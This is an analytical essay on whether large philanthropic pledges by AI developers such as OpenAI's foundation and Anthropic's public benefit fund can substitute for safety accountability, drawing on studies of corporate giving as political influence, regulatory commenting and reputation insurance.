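# Can Philanthropy by AI Developers Substitute for Safety Accountability?

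## What AI developers give, and what accountability means

Corporate philanthropy is the money, shares, products or staff time that a company, or a body it funds or controls, gives for public purposes without payment in return. It was until recently a minor activity among the companies that build the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models, but in October 2026 the promised sums became very large. On 18 October Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it would put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, criticised that plan and offered instead to give one of his own SpaceX shares to every American child, which eNCA's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) values at about $10.5 billion. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the maker of ChatGPT, had already promised $25 billion a year earlier. *La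 mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (De Vynck and Tiku, 2026) puts the pledges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk at about $300 billion, more than three times the size of the Gates Foundation.

Meanwhile, the donors' products are in dispute. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) covers one of the foundation's announcements alongside lawsuits alleging that chatbots worsen mental health crises and arguments over whether AI is fit for use in war. This raises the questions of whether philanthropy can substitute for safety accountability and whether it makes officials, critics and the public less inclined to ask for that accountability.

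Early reactions to the Anthropic fund were mixed. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) quoted the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who accused the company of trying to "curry public favor" while keeping control and resisting disclosure. Phil Buchanan, head of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the pledge but wanted to see evidence before getting excited.

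### Promises and payments

A donor can pledge money publicly, approve a particular grant, and pay it out, and these steps may be months or years apart. Companies tend to call all three a "commitment". The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion "commitment" of October 2025 had no time frame, as Beaty reported, which makes it a pledge. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic commits its shares "today", subject to stockholder approval. Five weeks later, after Anthropic's stock market debut, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) still described the 5% as something the company planned to do. Firmer figures exist for OpenAI. According to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of New York Times reporting, the foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the eight months to December 2026 and has paid out several hundred million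 dollars.

| Vehicle | Legal form | Pledged | Approved or paid by December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Public charity with about 26% of OpenAI | $25 billion, no time frame; at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026, partly the same money | Granted $7.6 million in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025; approved $1 billion in eight months of 2026, with several hundred million paid | Beaty; IT之家 |
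| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns | 5% of shares, about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion debut valuation | Still a plan in late November | Anthropic; Pollard |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | Personal pledges | 80% of their equity, $112 billion at the offering price | No total available | Pollard |
| Elon Musk | Personal pledge | One SpaceX share per American child, about $10.5 billion | Due in 2027 | eNCA |

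Google and Microsoft also give, mainly grants, software and training, through Google.org and Microsoft Elevate. The pledges by Musk and the Anthropic co-founders are personal, so they are not strictly corporate philanthropy, but they belong in the inventory because the donors run the companies and the gifts are company shares.

The large sums held by OpenAI's foundation are recent. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. According to Beaty, its nonprofit arm listed $51 million in expenses in 2018 and $3.3 million in 2019, the year it set up a for-profit business. In 2024 the nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions. The restructuring of October 2025 fixed the foundation's stake in the company at about 26%, worth roughly $130 billion at the valuation OpenAI then used. By the end of that year the foundation's holding was worth $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and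 $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. Those numbers come from the foundation's tax filing, which the New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) excerpts. The foundation's grants for 2025 equalled about 0.025% of its year-end assets.

That ratio is a little unfair. The foundation entered 2025 with about $14 million on hand, and nearly all its present wealth is stock in a company that has not yet gone public. Its later conduct is a better test. In March 2026 Bret Taylor, who chairs its board, said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, and listed four areas: life sciences and curing diseases, jobs and economic impact, "AI resilience", and community programmes. The foundation approved $1 billion several months before the year was up, though payments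 lag behind approvals. Part of the total is easy to trace, such as the more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets that Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced in September in *Public Data for Health*. On this evidence the one-year pledge was sound, but it is little guide to the $25 billion, which has no deadline.

Anthropic's sums are harder to state because they change with the share price. The eNCA article put the same 5% at about $70 billion, based on a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) put it at $100 billion, based on $2 trillion. For every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline, the board may, but need not, add another 2% of the shares to the fund. If the company's value rose by half and the board agreed, the fund's stake would grow to 7% and more than double in value.

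The co-founders' pledge is the larger one. If 80% of their equity is worth $112 billion, the seven of them would keep about $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average. Staff give too, and about half of them take part in a scheme under which the company matches their gifts of equity, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Olson described a three-to-one match for early hires. The scheme is expensive enough that the financial figures Anthropic showed to prospective investors included a non-cash charge for it, as Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. Anthropic says the fund, the co-founders' pledges and the staff scheme together amount to roughly 20% of its shares.

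Very little of this can reach charities soon. Pollard found that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and charities told him they were not counting on an immediate windfall. The historian Benjamin Soskis, whom he also interviewed, expects this generation of donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones, but notes that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

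### Legal forms and what they require

Wealthy donors in the United States can hold charitable money in several kinds of legal entity, which differ in how much they must distribute each year and how much they must disclose. A private foundation, such as the Gates Foundation, must distribute at least 5% of its endowment annually and file public tax returns. The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, so the 5% rule does not apply to it, but it also files public returns, which show what it granted in 2025.

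As a crude calculation, 5% of $167 billion is more than $8 billion a year. The foundation's $1 billion in eight months is about $1.5 billion a year, or less than 1% of its assets at the end of 2025, and those assets have almost certainly grown since. A charity that cannot easily sell its shares has some reason to give slowly, but the foundation can choose its own pace, which the law would not have allowed a private foundation to do.

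Anthropic chose an LLC, as Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, did for his own giving. An LLC has no minimum payout. A private foundation with $75 billion would have to distribute about $3.75 billion a year, but an LLC of the same size could distribute nothing for a decade without breaking any payout rule. An LLC also has to disclose less. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told Agence France-Presse that under this arrangement "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary". Anthropic, as the fund's owner, has promised that it will report on the fund's activities and that none of the fund's equity will go to lobbying or political giving.

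Anthropic has respectable reasons for choosing an LLC. It cites flexibility, since an LLC can pay individuals directly, and the company says it might do this for groups such as workers displaced by AI. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that a charity could not make some payouts of that kind, though he placed them in a "gray area" because it is less clear how the public benefits. Anthropic keeps control through the LLC but forgoes an early tax benefit. The arrangement is not a tax dodge, because the company can claim a deduction only once the shares reach a public charity.

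Whoever controls Anthropic therefore controls the fund. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, assigns 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters to a company that the co-founders own. After Anthropic goes public, the co-founders could decide any ordinary stockholder vote on the fund. A separate trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest, can elect most of the board.

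### The People-First AI Fund

The People-First AI Fund is the most visible of OpenAI's programmes and one of the smallest. The OpenAI Foundation launched it in September 2025 with $50 million for American nonprofits, and nearly 3,000 organisations applied. In December the foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 community groups, and it later distributed the remaining $9.5 million, mostly to health organisations (OpenAI Foundation, *Update on the People-First AI Fund*). The December grants account for almost everything the foundation gave away in 2025.

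A second round of $50 million followed on 1 October 2026, for 163 organisations in 35 states and Washington, D.C. The average grant rose from about $195,000 in the December wave to about $307,000. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists support services, arts and culture, and local journalism as the priorities. A legal aid office in Bakersfield, California, is testing AI tools for taking on new clients, and the Nashville Jazz Workshop wants to make its concert archive searchable.

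The terms are generous. The grants are unrestricted, so recipients decide how to spend them, and the published terms would allow a local newspaper to use its grant to investigate OpenAI. Recipients in the 2026 round could also use any company's AI tools or none, which weakens any claim that the fund is a sales channel. The fund does assume that recipients are interested in AI, however, and its three priorities do not include testing whether models are safe.

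### The four parts of accountability

Safety accountability means that a developer must meet a standard, disclose evidence, answer to a judge it does not control, and face consequences if it fails. For a company whose chatbot talks with teenagers, the standard would specify how the chatbot must respond when a user mentions suicide. The evidence would be test results and records of real failures, in a form that outsiders can check. The judge could be a regulator, court or auditor that the company can neither choose nor dismiss. The consequence might be a fine, damages, or an order to withdraw the product.

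Accountability requires a standard, disclosure of evidence, an outside judge, and a consequence for failing. Without a standard, there is nothing to judge the company against. If disclosure is optional, the judge must rely on what the company chooses to share. Without an outside judge or a consequence, a public promise about safety is a voluntary commitment, which no outside body can enforce.

Existing arrangements supply some parts of accountability. A lawsuit over a chatbot has an independent judge and a real consequence, and it can force a company to produce documents, but it usually begins after someone has been harmed. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. This standard is loose, and the company's own directors apply it. OpenAI's foundation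 can appoint the company's board, but the foundation is part of the same organisation, and Taylor chairs both boards.

Giving supplies even fewer of these. The foundation's tax return reports its grants but contains nothing about how a model behaves. Mittendorf similarly told Beaty that people look at the finances, but that it matters equally "whether the product they are developing is serving humanity as they envisioned". Most of the money is not for model safety. Taylor's announcement lists "AI model safety" as one of three initial topics within one of the four areas, alongside children's wellbeing and biosecurity. Anthropic keeps its safety research inside the company, saying the work has commercial as well as public value, and intends the fund for other things.

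Still, grants can pay for some of what accountability requires. The foundation says it wants to support independent testing and stronger industry standards, and a regulator would need good tests. But a grant alone cannot oblige OpenAI to hold back a model that fails one.

### Two senses of substitution

Whether giving can substitute for accountability depends on which function of accountability it is meant to replace. Suppose a teenager dies after long conversations with a chatbot, and the chatbot's maker then gives $20 million to a youth counselling charity.

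The gift would be a functional substitute if it did what accountability would have done, for instance if counselling prevented as many chatbot-related deaths as a compulsory redesign. That is possible but difficult, because the charity would have to reach the chatbot's teenage users before a crisis, while the product that helped cause the harm stayed the same. The charity might also save many young people who had never used a chatbot. That would be a great good and could even outweigh the original harm, but it would not make the chatbot any safer for its next user.

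Political substitution, by contrast, occurs if the gift reduces the demand for accountability, whether or not it reduces the harm. For example, a legislator might drop a bill, a prosecutor might settle for less, or a parents' group that has received some of the money might soften its campaign. The company need not have intended this, so researchers can study the effect without establishing motive, which outsiders can seldom observe. Because figures on lives saved don't measure demand for accountability, researchers need to compare what legislators, prosecutors and campaigners did after the gift with what they would have done without it.

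The two effects can occur together or separately, and the political one can also work in the opposite direction. The counselling charity might see more cases, collect better data and end up campaigning for a law, which is easier if its funding is unrestricted.

Anthropic's fund may soon provide a real case, though in employment rather than model safety. If it pays workers who lose their jobs to AI, it will do part of what unemployment insurance does. Wolfolds finds the research on cash payments encouraging but thinks they should complement public insurance and retraining, not replace them. She also points to the practical difficulty of deciding who has lost a job because of AI, which a company-run scheme would have to do on its own authority.

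## Charitable giving as political influence

A company that wants less accountability can try to influence the officials who would impose it. American companies commonly do this with members of Congress by hiring lobbyists or running a political action committee (PAC), which collects money from staff and passes limited sums to candidates. Both leave a public record. A grant to a youth centre in a legislator's district appears in neither record, although the legislator can take credit for the centre at the next election.

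In 2010, the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 to a charity named after Joe Baca, a California congressman. Baca sat on the House Financial Services Committee while Walmart was fighting Visa and Mastercard over card fees. The grant may have been innocent. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) uses the case to introduce a large-scale test of whether corporate foundations give more in a legislator's district when that legislator becomes more useful to the company.

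### Matching grants to committee seats

The four economists studied 324 foundations attached to large American companies from 1998 to 2014. They used the foundations' tax returns, which list the name, city and state of the recipient of every grant above a few thousand dollars, to place most recipients in a congressional district. From each company's lobbying disclosures, they identified the issue on which it spent the most in each two-year Congress. They then matched issues to the House committees that handle them, and counted how many of a company's top issues came before committees on which a given district's representative sat. For example, if a representative joins the Financial Services Committee, her district's count goes up for a bank that lobbies mainly on banking but not for a drug maker.

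A simple correlation between these counts and grants would prove little. Bank of America gives to charities in New York because many of its staff live there, and New York's representatives may want seats on Financial Services because their constituents work in finance. Bertrand and colleagues therefore added fixed effects, which are separate baselines that absorb steady differences between the things a study compares. One set gives each pairing of foundation and district its own baseline, which removes the effect of the bank's lasting interest in New York. Another gives each district a baseline in each Congress, in case a district becomes attractive to every donor at once, and a third accounts for years when a foundation gave more everywhere. The study can then test whether a foundation gives a district more than usual when the district's representative becomes more relevant to the foundation's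 company.

When the measure of relevant issues rises by 1%, a corporate foundation's grants to the representative's district rise only slightly, by about 0.040%, while the company's PAC contributions to the representative rise by about 0.637%.

The economists also examined what happened when a representative left Congress. In a departing member's final term, foundation grants to the district were about 5% lower than expected and PAC money about 27% lower, on the paper's logarithmic scale. Both recovered as the successor gained seniority. Local charities' needs presumably did not follow the same cycle. This test is weaker than the main one because it cannot include the baseline for each district in each Congress, so a local shock that coincided with the departure could account for some of the drop.

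Members of Congress must also disclose the boards on which they sit, and these forms linked 451 members to 1,087 nonprofits. According to the paper's introduction, a nonprofit is more than four times more likely to receive corporate foundation grants if a politician sits on its board. The regression behind this claim counts donors. A connected nonprofit had about 4.6 more corporate foundations among its donors than an unconnected one of similar size, place and field, while the average nonprofit had 0.08 such donors. The gap is large, but politicians like to join prominent charities, which attract donors anyway. When the economists followed the same company and the same charity over time, each additional relevant issue raised the chance of a grant by only about 3.5%, from a base of 0.4% a year.

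### How the estimate of $1.13 billion works

Nobody can see which grants are political, so the economists compared grants with PAC money. They assumed that all PAC money is political and that politically motivated grants respond to committee seats as strongly as PAC money does. Under these assumptions, a 1% rise in relevance increases political grants by 0.637% and leaves other grants unchanged. Since total grants rise by 0.040%, political grants must make up 0.040 / 0.637 of the total, or 6.3%.

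American companies gave about $18 billion to charity in 2014, and 6.3% of that is about $1.13 billion. This is roughly 2.5 times what PACs gave to candidates in a year and 35% of what companies and other groups spent on federal lobbying.

The 6.3% estimate of the political share depends on the assumption that a committee seat raises the usefulness of PAC money and charity by the same proportion. Bertrand and colleagues saw no reason to expect a difference but could not test this directly. If a seat raised the usefulness of PAC money twice as much as that of charity, the political share would double to 12.6%, or about $2.3 billion. If charity gained more, the share would be below 6.3%. Even under the equal-proportion assumption, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7% to 10.4%, and a less demanding set of baselines gives 15.9%.

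Multiplying 6.3% by $18 billion also assumes that the rate for foundations applies to all corporate giving. The data cover only foundations, and corporate foundations gave about $5.5 billion in 2014. Companies gave most of the rest directly, without having to name the recipients. If we apply 6.3% to the foundations alone, we get about $350 million, which is less than the $464 million a year that PACs gave. The economists suspect that direct gifts are more political than foundation grants, since a company with something to hide would avoid foundations, which file public returns. That's plausible, but the headline comparison with PACs still relies on gifts that the researchers never saw.

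These numbers measure attempts at influence. The economists state that their method cannot measure what companies received in return, and a company may court a legislator for years and get nothing. The paper therefore supports the claim that some corporate charity has a political purpose, but it does not show that the $1.13 billion bought any favours.

### What grantees tell regulators

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), a later study of federal regulators by the same economists and Brad Hackinen, came closer to measuring results. Before a federal agency makes a rule, it must usually publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them. Officials know that a company will argue for its own interests, so they may give more weight to a nonprofit that appears to have reached the same view independently. The study used nearly a million comments that organisations submitted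 between 2003 and 2016, and matched the companies and nonprofits that wrote them to records of foundation grants.

A company and a nonprofit were 76% more likely to comment on the same rule in a given year if the company had given the nonprofit a grant that year or the year before. The baseline is only 0.175% of all possible pairs, so the increase is about 0.13 percentage points. In the strictest version of the analysis, grants made in the year after the comments had no association with joint commenting, which is hard to explain if the company and the nonprofit simply shared a long-standing interest.

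After a grant, the comments of a company and its grantee also became more similar in wording. The economists scored the similarity of two texts from the words they contain, giving more weight to rare words, and found an increase of 6.1% of a standard deviation over what was normal for that pair. The increase is small, and the statistical evidence for it is marginal. The economists also checked whether grantees were using the donor's vocabulary to argue against the donor, and found no sign of this.

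Agencies seemed to take grantees' comments into account. When a recent grantee had commented on the same rule as its donor, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was 16% of a standard deviation closer to the donor's comment than to comments on that rule from other companies without such help. Agencies also cited these donors 33% more often and were more than twice as likely to cite them at all. These citation results come only from agencies that habitually name commenters. Across all agencies, the differences are much smaller, and some are not statistically significant.

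The grants did not necessarily change the rules. A company that cares a lot about a rule will probably do several things at once, such as writing a better comment, calling officials and encouraging its grantees to write. Either the better comment or the calls, which leave no public record, could explain why the agency's language came to resemble the company's. Bertrand and colleagues controlled for spending on lobbyists, and their estimate did not change, but the control is rough because lobbying reports do not divide spending by agency.

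The study measured similarity to the agency's explanation of its decision, which is separate from the binding rule. If an agency described a company's objection at length and then rejected it, the explanation would still score as similar. The study's most cautious interpretation is that the company got more of the regulator's attention.

Some nonprofits may change their position for money, while others may already agree with the company and use the grant to pay for staff time to comment. The second case is much less sinister, but it can still mislead an official who does not know about the grant and counts the nonprofit as independent. A disclosure rule would help without banning anyone from giving or commenting.

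### OpenAI's restructuring and its $50 million fund

OpenAI's $50 million fund for community groups, the People-First AI Fund, is open to this kind of suspicion because the company announced it while the attorneys general of Delaware and California were reviewing its planned restructuring. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California. Both attorneys general supervise charitable assets in their states and could have gone to court to block the restructuring.

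| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI sets out a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation |
| April 2025 | OpenAI convenes a commission to advise on the work of its nonprofit |
| May 2025 | After talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI says the nonprofit will keep control of the company |
| July 2025 | The commission reports, and OpenAI announces a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community groups |
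| September 2025 | The fund opens for applications |
| 28 October 2025 | Both attorneys general allow the restructuring to proceed, on conditions that include safety governance |
| December 2025 | The foundation awards $40.5 million to 208 groups |

On an unfriendly reading, OpenAI advertised money for local charities when two elected officials had to decide its future. Both could expect some credit from voters if the money reached their states. The grants came after the decision, but that does not refute this reading, since a promise can influence someone before the money arrives. In October, applicants were still waiting to hear whether they would receive a grant.

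But the attorneys general had a legal duty to ask whether OpenAI's charitable assets would serve charitable purposes, so OpenAI had good reason to show them that its nonprofit would do real charitable work. A grant programme was direct evidence on that question, whereas Walmart's $6,000 to the Baca charity had nothing to do with card fees. The $50 million fund was also tiny, at about 0.04% of the $130 billion stake that the foundation received in October.

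The timing fits better with OpenAI responding to pressure. Its largest concession, on control, came in May, two months before it announced the fund. By then it had set up a commission to consult community groups, and it announced the fund within days of the commission's report. But critics had asked for an independent nonprofit with its full share of the company's value, and a grant programme is much easier to provide. OpenAI may have wanted to address its critics' concerns, weaken their opposition, or both.

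The sequence is weak evidence of responsiveness and very little evidence of influence over the attorneys general. One company and one decision are not enough to settle either question. Better evidence would be correspondence in which the company or the officials discussed the fund, or a comparison of awards in California and Delaware with awards to similar applicants elsewhere. Even a disproportionate number of grants in California would need to be interpreted carefully, because the state has many nonprofits and OpenAI is based there.

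### Community grants for data centres

A data centre usually needs permission from a county or city, and often a deal with the local electricity company. Companies that build data centres commonly offer something to the host community. Meta, for instance, gives grants to schools and nonprofits near its data centres. These grants can benefit communities whose officials will vote on the next building.

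Electric utilities are the nearest precedent because they too need local goodwill and regulators' approval. Bertrand and colleagues describe the case of Florida Power and Light, which gave $225,000 to the Florida conference of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. In 2014 the utility doubled its donations while pressing the state to restrict rooftop solar power and weaken energy-efficiency goals. The NAACP conference filed comments taken word for word from the utility's lobbying material. The state commission cited those comments and cut the efficiency goals by 90%.

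A Cleveland church leader who had voiced concerns about a plan by the utility FirstEnergy later became the lead signatory of a letter supporting the plan. In the year he signed, his church received $100,000 from the company's foundation.

These cases are a poor guide to how often such things happen, because they became public through the work of journalists, courts and campaigners, who rarely report on a utility that donates and asks for nothing in return. Data-centre developers also differ from utilities. A utility has captive customers and returns to the same commission year after year, while a developer may need only one approval and can threaten to build in another county.

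The November 2026 elections suggest that whatever the companies offered was not enough to win voters over. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, found support for restrictions in ten states. The main concerns Betz reported included local control and electricity costs, which a grant to a school would not reduce.

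This doesn't quite test the effect of the grants, because ballot measures tend to appear where opposition is already strong. If a grant helps a project win approval at a quiet council meeting, there may never be a ballot measure. A proper test would compare similar projects with and without grants, and record when each company made its offer.

A study of this influence would also have to separate gifts from permit conditions. Councils sometimes require a company to fund something, such as a new substation or a fire engine, as part of its permit. That payment is a price or a form of compensation, and the council can enforce it. With a voluntary grant, the company can stop paying once the building is up. Residents may care little about the difference until the payments stop.

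### Openly political money

AI developers and their backers also spend money on politics without presenting it as charity. They mainly use super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. They also use 501(c)(4) organisations, nonprofits that can campaign on policy and need not publish their donors' names. Neither is a charity in the ordinary sense, and donors cannot deduct their gifts as charitable contributions.

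Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4). When it gave the first $20 million in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed the policies it wanted the group to support, including transparency rules for the most powerful models and opposition to federal laws that would override state laws without offering stronger protection. When it announced the second $20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) argued that governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties and block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

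Anthropic is paying a group to campaign for rules that require evidence, outside judgement and consequences, which is hard to see as buying leniency. The company may benefit if the rules suit its practices or burden its rivals more. But the proposals would apply to Anthropic too, and its money would be a political substitute for accountability only if it reduced the demand for accountability.

Anthropic said in its July announcement that neither gift may be used to influence the election of a candidate, a restriction its February announcement did not mention. The restriction may have limited effect, because $20 million for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reported that Public First Action has links to three super PACs, and named Anthropic as the group's only disclosed donor in February, although the group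 had raised nearly $50 million. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC network.

The largest opposing network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife each gave it $12.5 million in 2025, according to NOTUS. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). These gifts came from individuals, so they do not establish what OpenAI wanted as a company. Meta backs three super PACs of its own.

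AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York over Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a lower combined total of $21.3 million. Bores lost despite the greater spending on his side, and the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

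The industry's spending was no more successful in November. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing a losing candidate in South Carolina, its largest outlay on a competitive general election race. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that AI and cryptocurrency groups, counted together, had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result. The money may still have had influence. Legislators who watched the campaign against Bores may think twice before writing a similar law, and a friendly member in a safe seat can still vote the industry's way. But voters, opponents and journalists could see much of what the networks were doing and object to it.

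Charity is harder to object to than political spending. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand and colleagues warn that stricter control of visible political spending may push companies towards less visible kinds. An election defeat could have a similar effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If other donors agree, grants to popular local causes may start to look like a better investment. This prediction is based on incentives, and there is no good evidence that any AI developer has yet moved its money from politics to charity for this reason.

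### Could researchers detect gifts through an LLC?

The 2020 method requires a public list of grants with names, places and dates. The OpenAI Foundation publishes one in its tax returns, but Anthropic's planned LLC has no duty to do so. Charities that receive the LLC's money would report large donors to the tax authorities, but the public copies of those forms normally omit donors' names. As things stand, the method would therefore miss the LLC's gifts.

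*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* has this gap for direct corporate gifts, and *Hall of Mirrors* excludes large gifts by executives for the same reason. These omissions were a minor problem for most of the companies studied, but they would make a similar study of Anthropic nearly useless, because the LLC and the co-founders' personal pledges account for most of the promised money.

Even the OpenAI Foundation's tax returns would not soon provide enough data for a convincing result. The main regression in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* used about 618,000 combinations of foundation, district and Congress, and its estimate was still fairly imprecise. One foundation gives 435 combinations per Congress, one for each House district. Calculating a ratio comparable to the 6.3% figure also requires a long record of PAC contributions from the same company, which the AI developers are too young to have.

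The 6.3% figure is an average across established companies that had been lobbying Congress for years, so it cannot show how much of OpenAI's giving is political or whether a particular grant, such as one for medical datasets, had a political purpose. Applying it to the $1 billion that OpenAI's foundation approved in eight months of 2026 gives $63 million, which is not far below what AI super PACs spent on the elections, but the true share for OpenAI could be zero or several times higher.

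The method would also miss some of the most important decisions because it tracks committee seats in Congress, while states such as New York have been writing their own AI laws. To cover those states, a researcher would need to match grants to state legislative districts and committees, and state lobbying records vary in quality.

The approach of *Hall of Mirrors* is easier to adapt. A researcher could list the groups that receive money from an AI developer and check whether, after a grant, they comment on proposed AI rules more often or in language closer to the donor's. Most of OpenAI's community grantees look like unlikely commenters, but so did a homeless shelter in Louisiana that wrote to the Federal Communications Commission in support of AT&T's merger with T-Mobile. AT&T's foundation had given the shelter money five months before the company announced the merger. OpenAI's grants are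 unrestricted, so its grantees can also comment against the company, and a fair study would count those comments too.

Anthropic could make such research possible without changing the fund's legal form. It has promised to report on the fund's activities. A yearly file listing each recipient, address, date and amount would give researchers roughly what they get from a foundation's tax return, whereas totals by cause and a few success stories would not.

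## Goodwill, leniency and arts sponsorship

A gift can help a company even if no official takes any credit for it. Prosecutors, jurors, investors and customers may think better of the company and go easier on it when something goes wrong. In *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, Pillai (2026) interprets the pledges by Anthropic and Musk this way, as attempts to blunt the resentment AI developers expect over lost jobs and data centres that use up local resources. Pillai offers no evidence of what the donors intended. Researchers have tested whether goodwill earns companies leniency in other industries, with conflicting results.

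### Goodwill as insurance

Reputation insurance is the idea that goodwill earned in advance reduces the penalties and blame a company faces when it later does harm. Paul Godfrey, a management scholar at Brigham Young University, developed it in a 2005 paper on corporate philanthropy. After an accident, outsiders usually lack the information to be sure whether the company was careless or unlucky, and a record of generosity gives them a reason to believe it was unlucky. Godfrey told Management Issues that for a company with such a record "fines will be less, boycotts may be shorter".

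Suppose a hypothetical AI developer has a 10% chance each year of incurring a $500 million penalty, an expected cost of $50 million a year. If goodwill cuts the penalty by a fifth, to $400 million, the expected cost falls to $40 million. The goodwill is then worth $10 million a year, and the company could spend up to that amount on charity without losing money, even if it cared nothing for the cause.

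The same goodwill could make the company less careful. Suppose extra testing would cost $45 million a year and remove the risk. Testing would save the developer $5 million a year without goodwill, but with goodwill it would cost $5 million more than the penalties it prevents. A developer that considers only money would then skip the testing, and the public would get up to $10 million of charity but still bear the whole risk.

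Insurance alone does not explain the largest pledges well. Pillai puts the shares Anthropic has promised at $48 billion, using a valuation from before the company went public. The company would have to expect $240 billion in penalties for a one-fifth discount on them to be worth even that much. A grant programme of a few million dollars a year is much easier to justify as insurance.

Some managers think of charity as insurance. Peloza (2005), in *Corporate Social Responsibility as Reputation Insurance*, interviewed 15 managers at nine companies about their giving, and they mentioned protection as often as gains. One, at an energy company with pipelines, said, "You can screw up but you've got this reputation behind you". Another said that local leaders had helped the company in the media when it closed a plant because of its past donations. A local branch of the charity United Way helped choose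 the companies for their experience as donors, so they do not represent business in general. The interviews also cannot show whether giving actually protects a company when something goes wrong.

### Fines for foreign bribery

The closest test of official leniency uses cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, an American law against bribing foreign officials. Companies settle almost all of these cases by bargaining with prosecutors. In *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hong, Kubik and colleagues (2019) examined 131 cases from 1989 to 2016 to see whether companies with better social ratings paid less for similar offences.

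The researchers measured each sanction against the revenue that the company had gained from its bribes. They took ratings from the research firm KLD, which assessed companies on about 60 environmental, social and governance (ESG) indicators and subtracted the concerns from the strengths. A score one point higher was associated with a sanction about 30% lower, or $6.6 million less on the average sanction of $22 million.

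A well-rated company may have committed a milder offence in ways the case records do not show. To address this, Hong and colleagues used an instrument, a variable that affects a company's fine only through its score. They chose the length of the legal code in the company's home state, measured in kilobytes and adjusted for population. Companies in states with longer codes tend to have higher scores, but state codes do not govern bribes paid abroad, and the economists found no correlation between code length and the size of the bribes. This method raised the estimated discount to 65%, or $14.3 million. The economists think the first estimate was too low because ESG scores are a noisy measure of reputation.

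The instrument is clever but imperfect, because a company in a heavily regulated state may have a bigger compliance department and more experienced lawyers, and both could reduce a fine regardless of goodwill. Some of the discount may also be deserved. Hong and colleagues expect companies given the benefit of the doubt to cooperate more, and prosecutors have good reason to reward cooperation.

The larger problem is that the score covers much more than charity. Giving more than 1.5% of pre-tax earnings to charity counts as one strength, but so can a well-funded retirement plan, and the study does not separate them. The study is fairly good evidence that prosecutors treat well-regarded companies more leniently, but the 30% figure does not measure the effect of donations alone.

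Juries may matter as much as prosecutors, because a company that fears a bad verdict will pay more to settle. Hong and colleagues cite Lauren Cohen and Umit Gurun's finding that companies facing jury trials direct advertising and ESG activities to the area where the jurors are likely to live. As lawsuits over chatbots approach trial, a researcher could check whether the OpenAI Foundation's grants are concentrated near the courthouses.

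### Recalls and share prices

Other tests use the stock market. When bad news breaks, investors estimate what it will cost the company in fines, lawsuits and lost customers, and the share price moves. Researchers subtract the movement they would have expected without the news and treat the rest as its effect.

On this measure, Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009), in *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value*, found that corporate social responsibility (CSR) gave companies an "insurance-like" benefit when it was aimed at society at large, but not when it was aimed at trading partners. CSR is the wider set of voluntary activities that includes philanthropy. The study covered 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies from 1993 to 2003.

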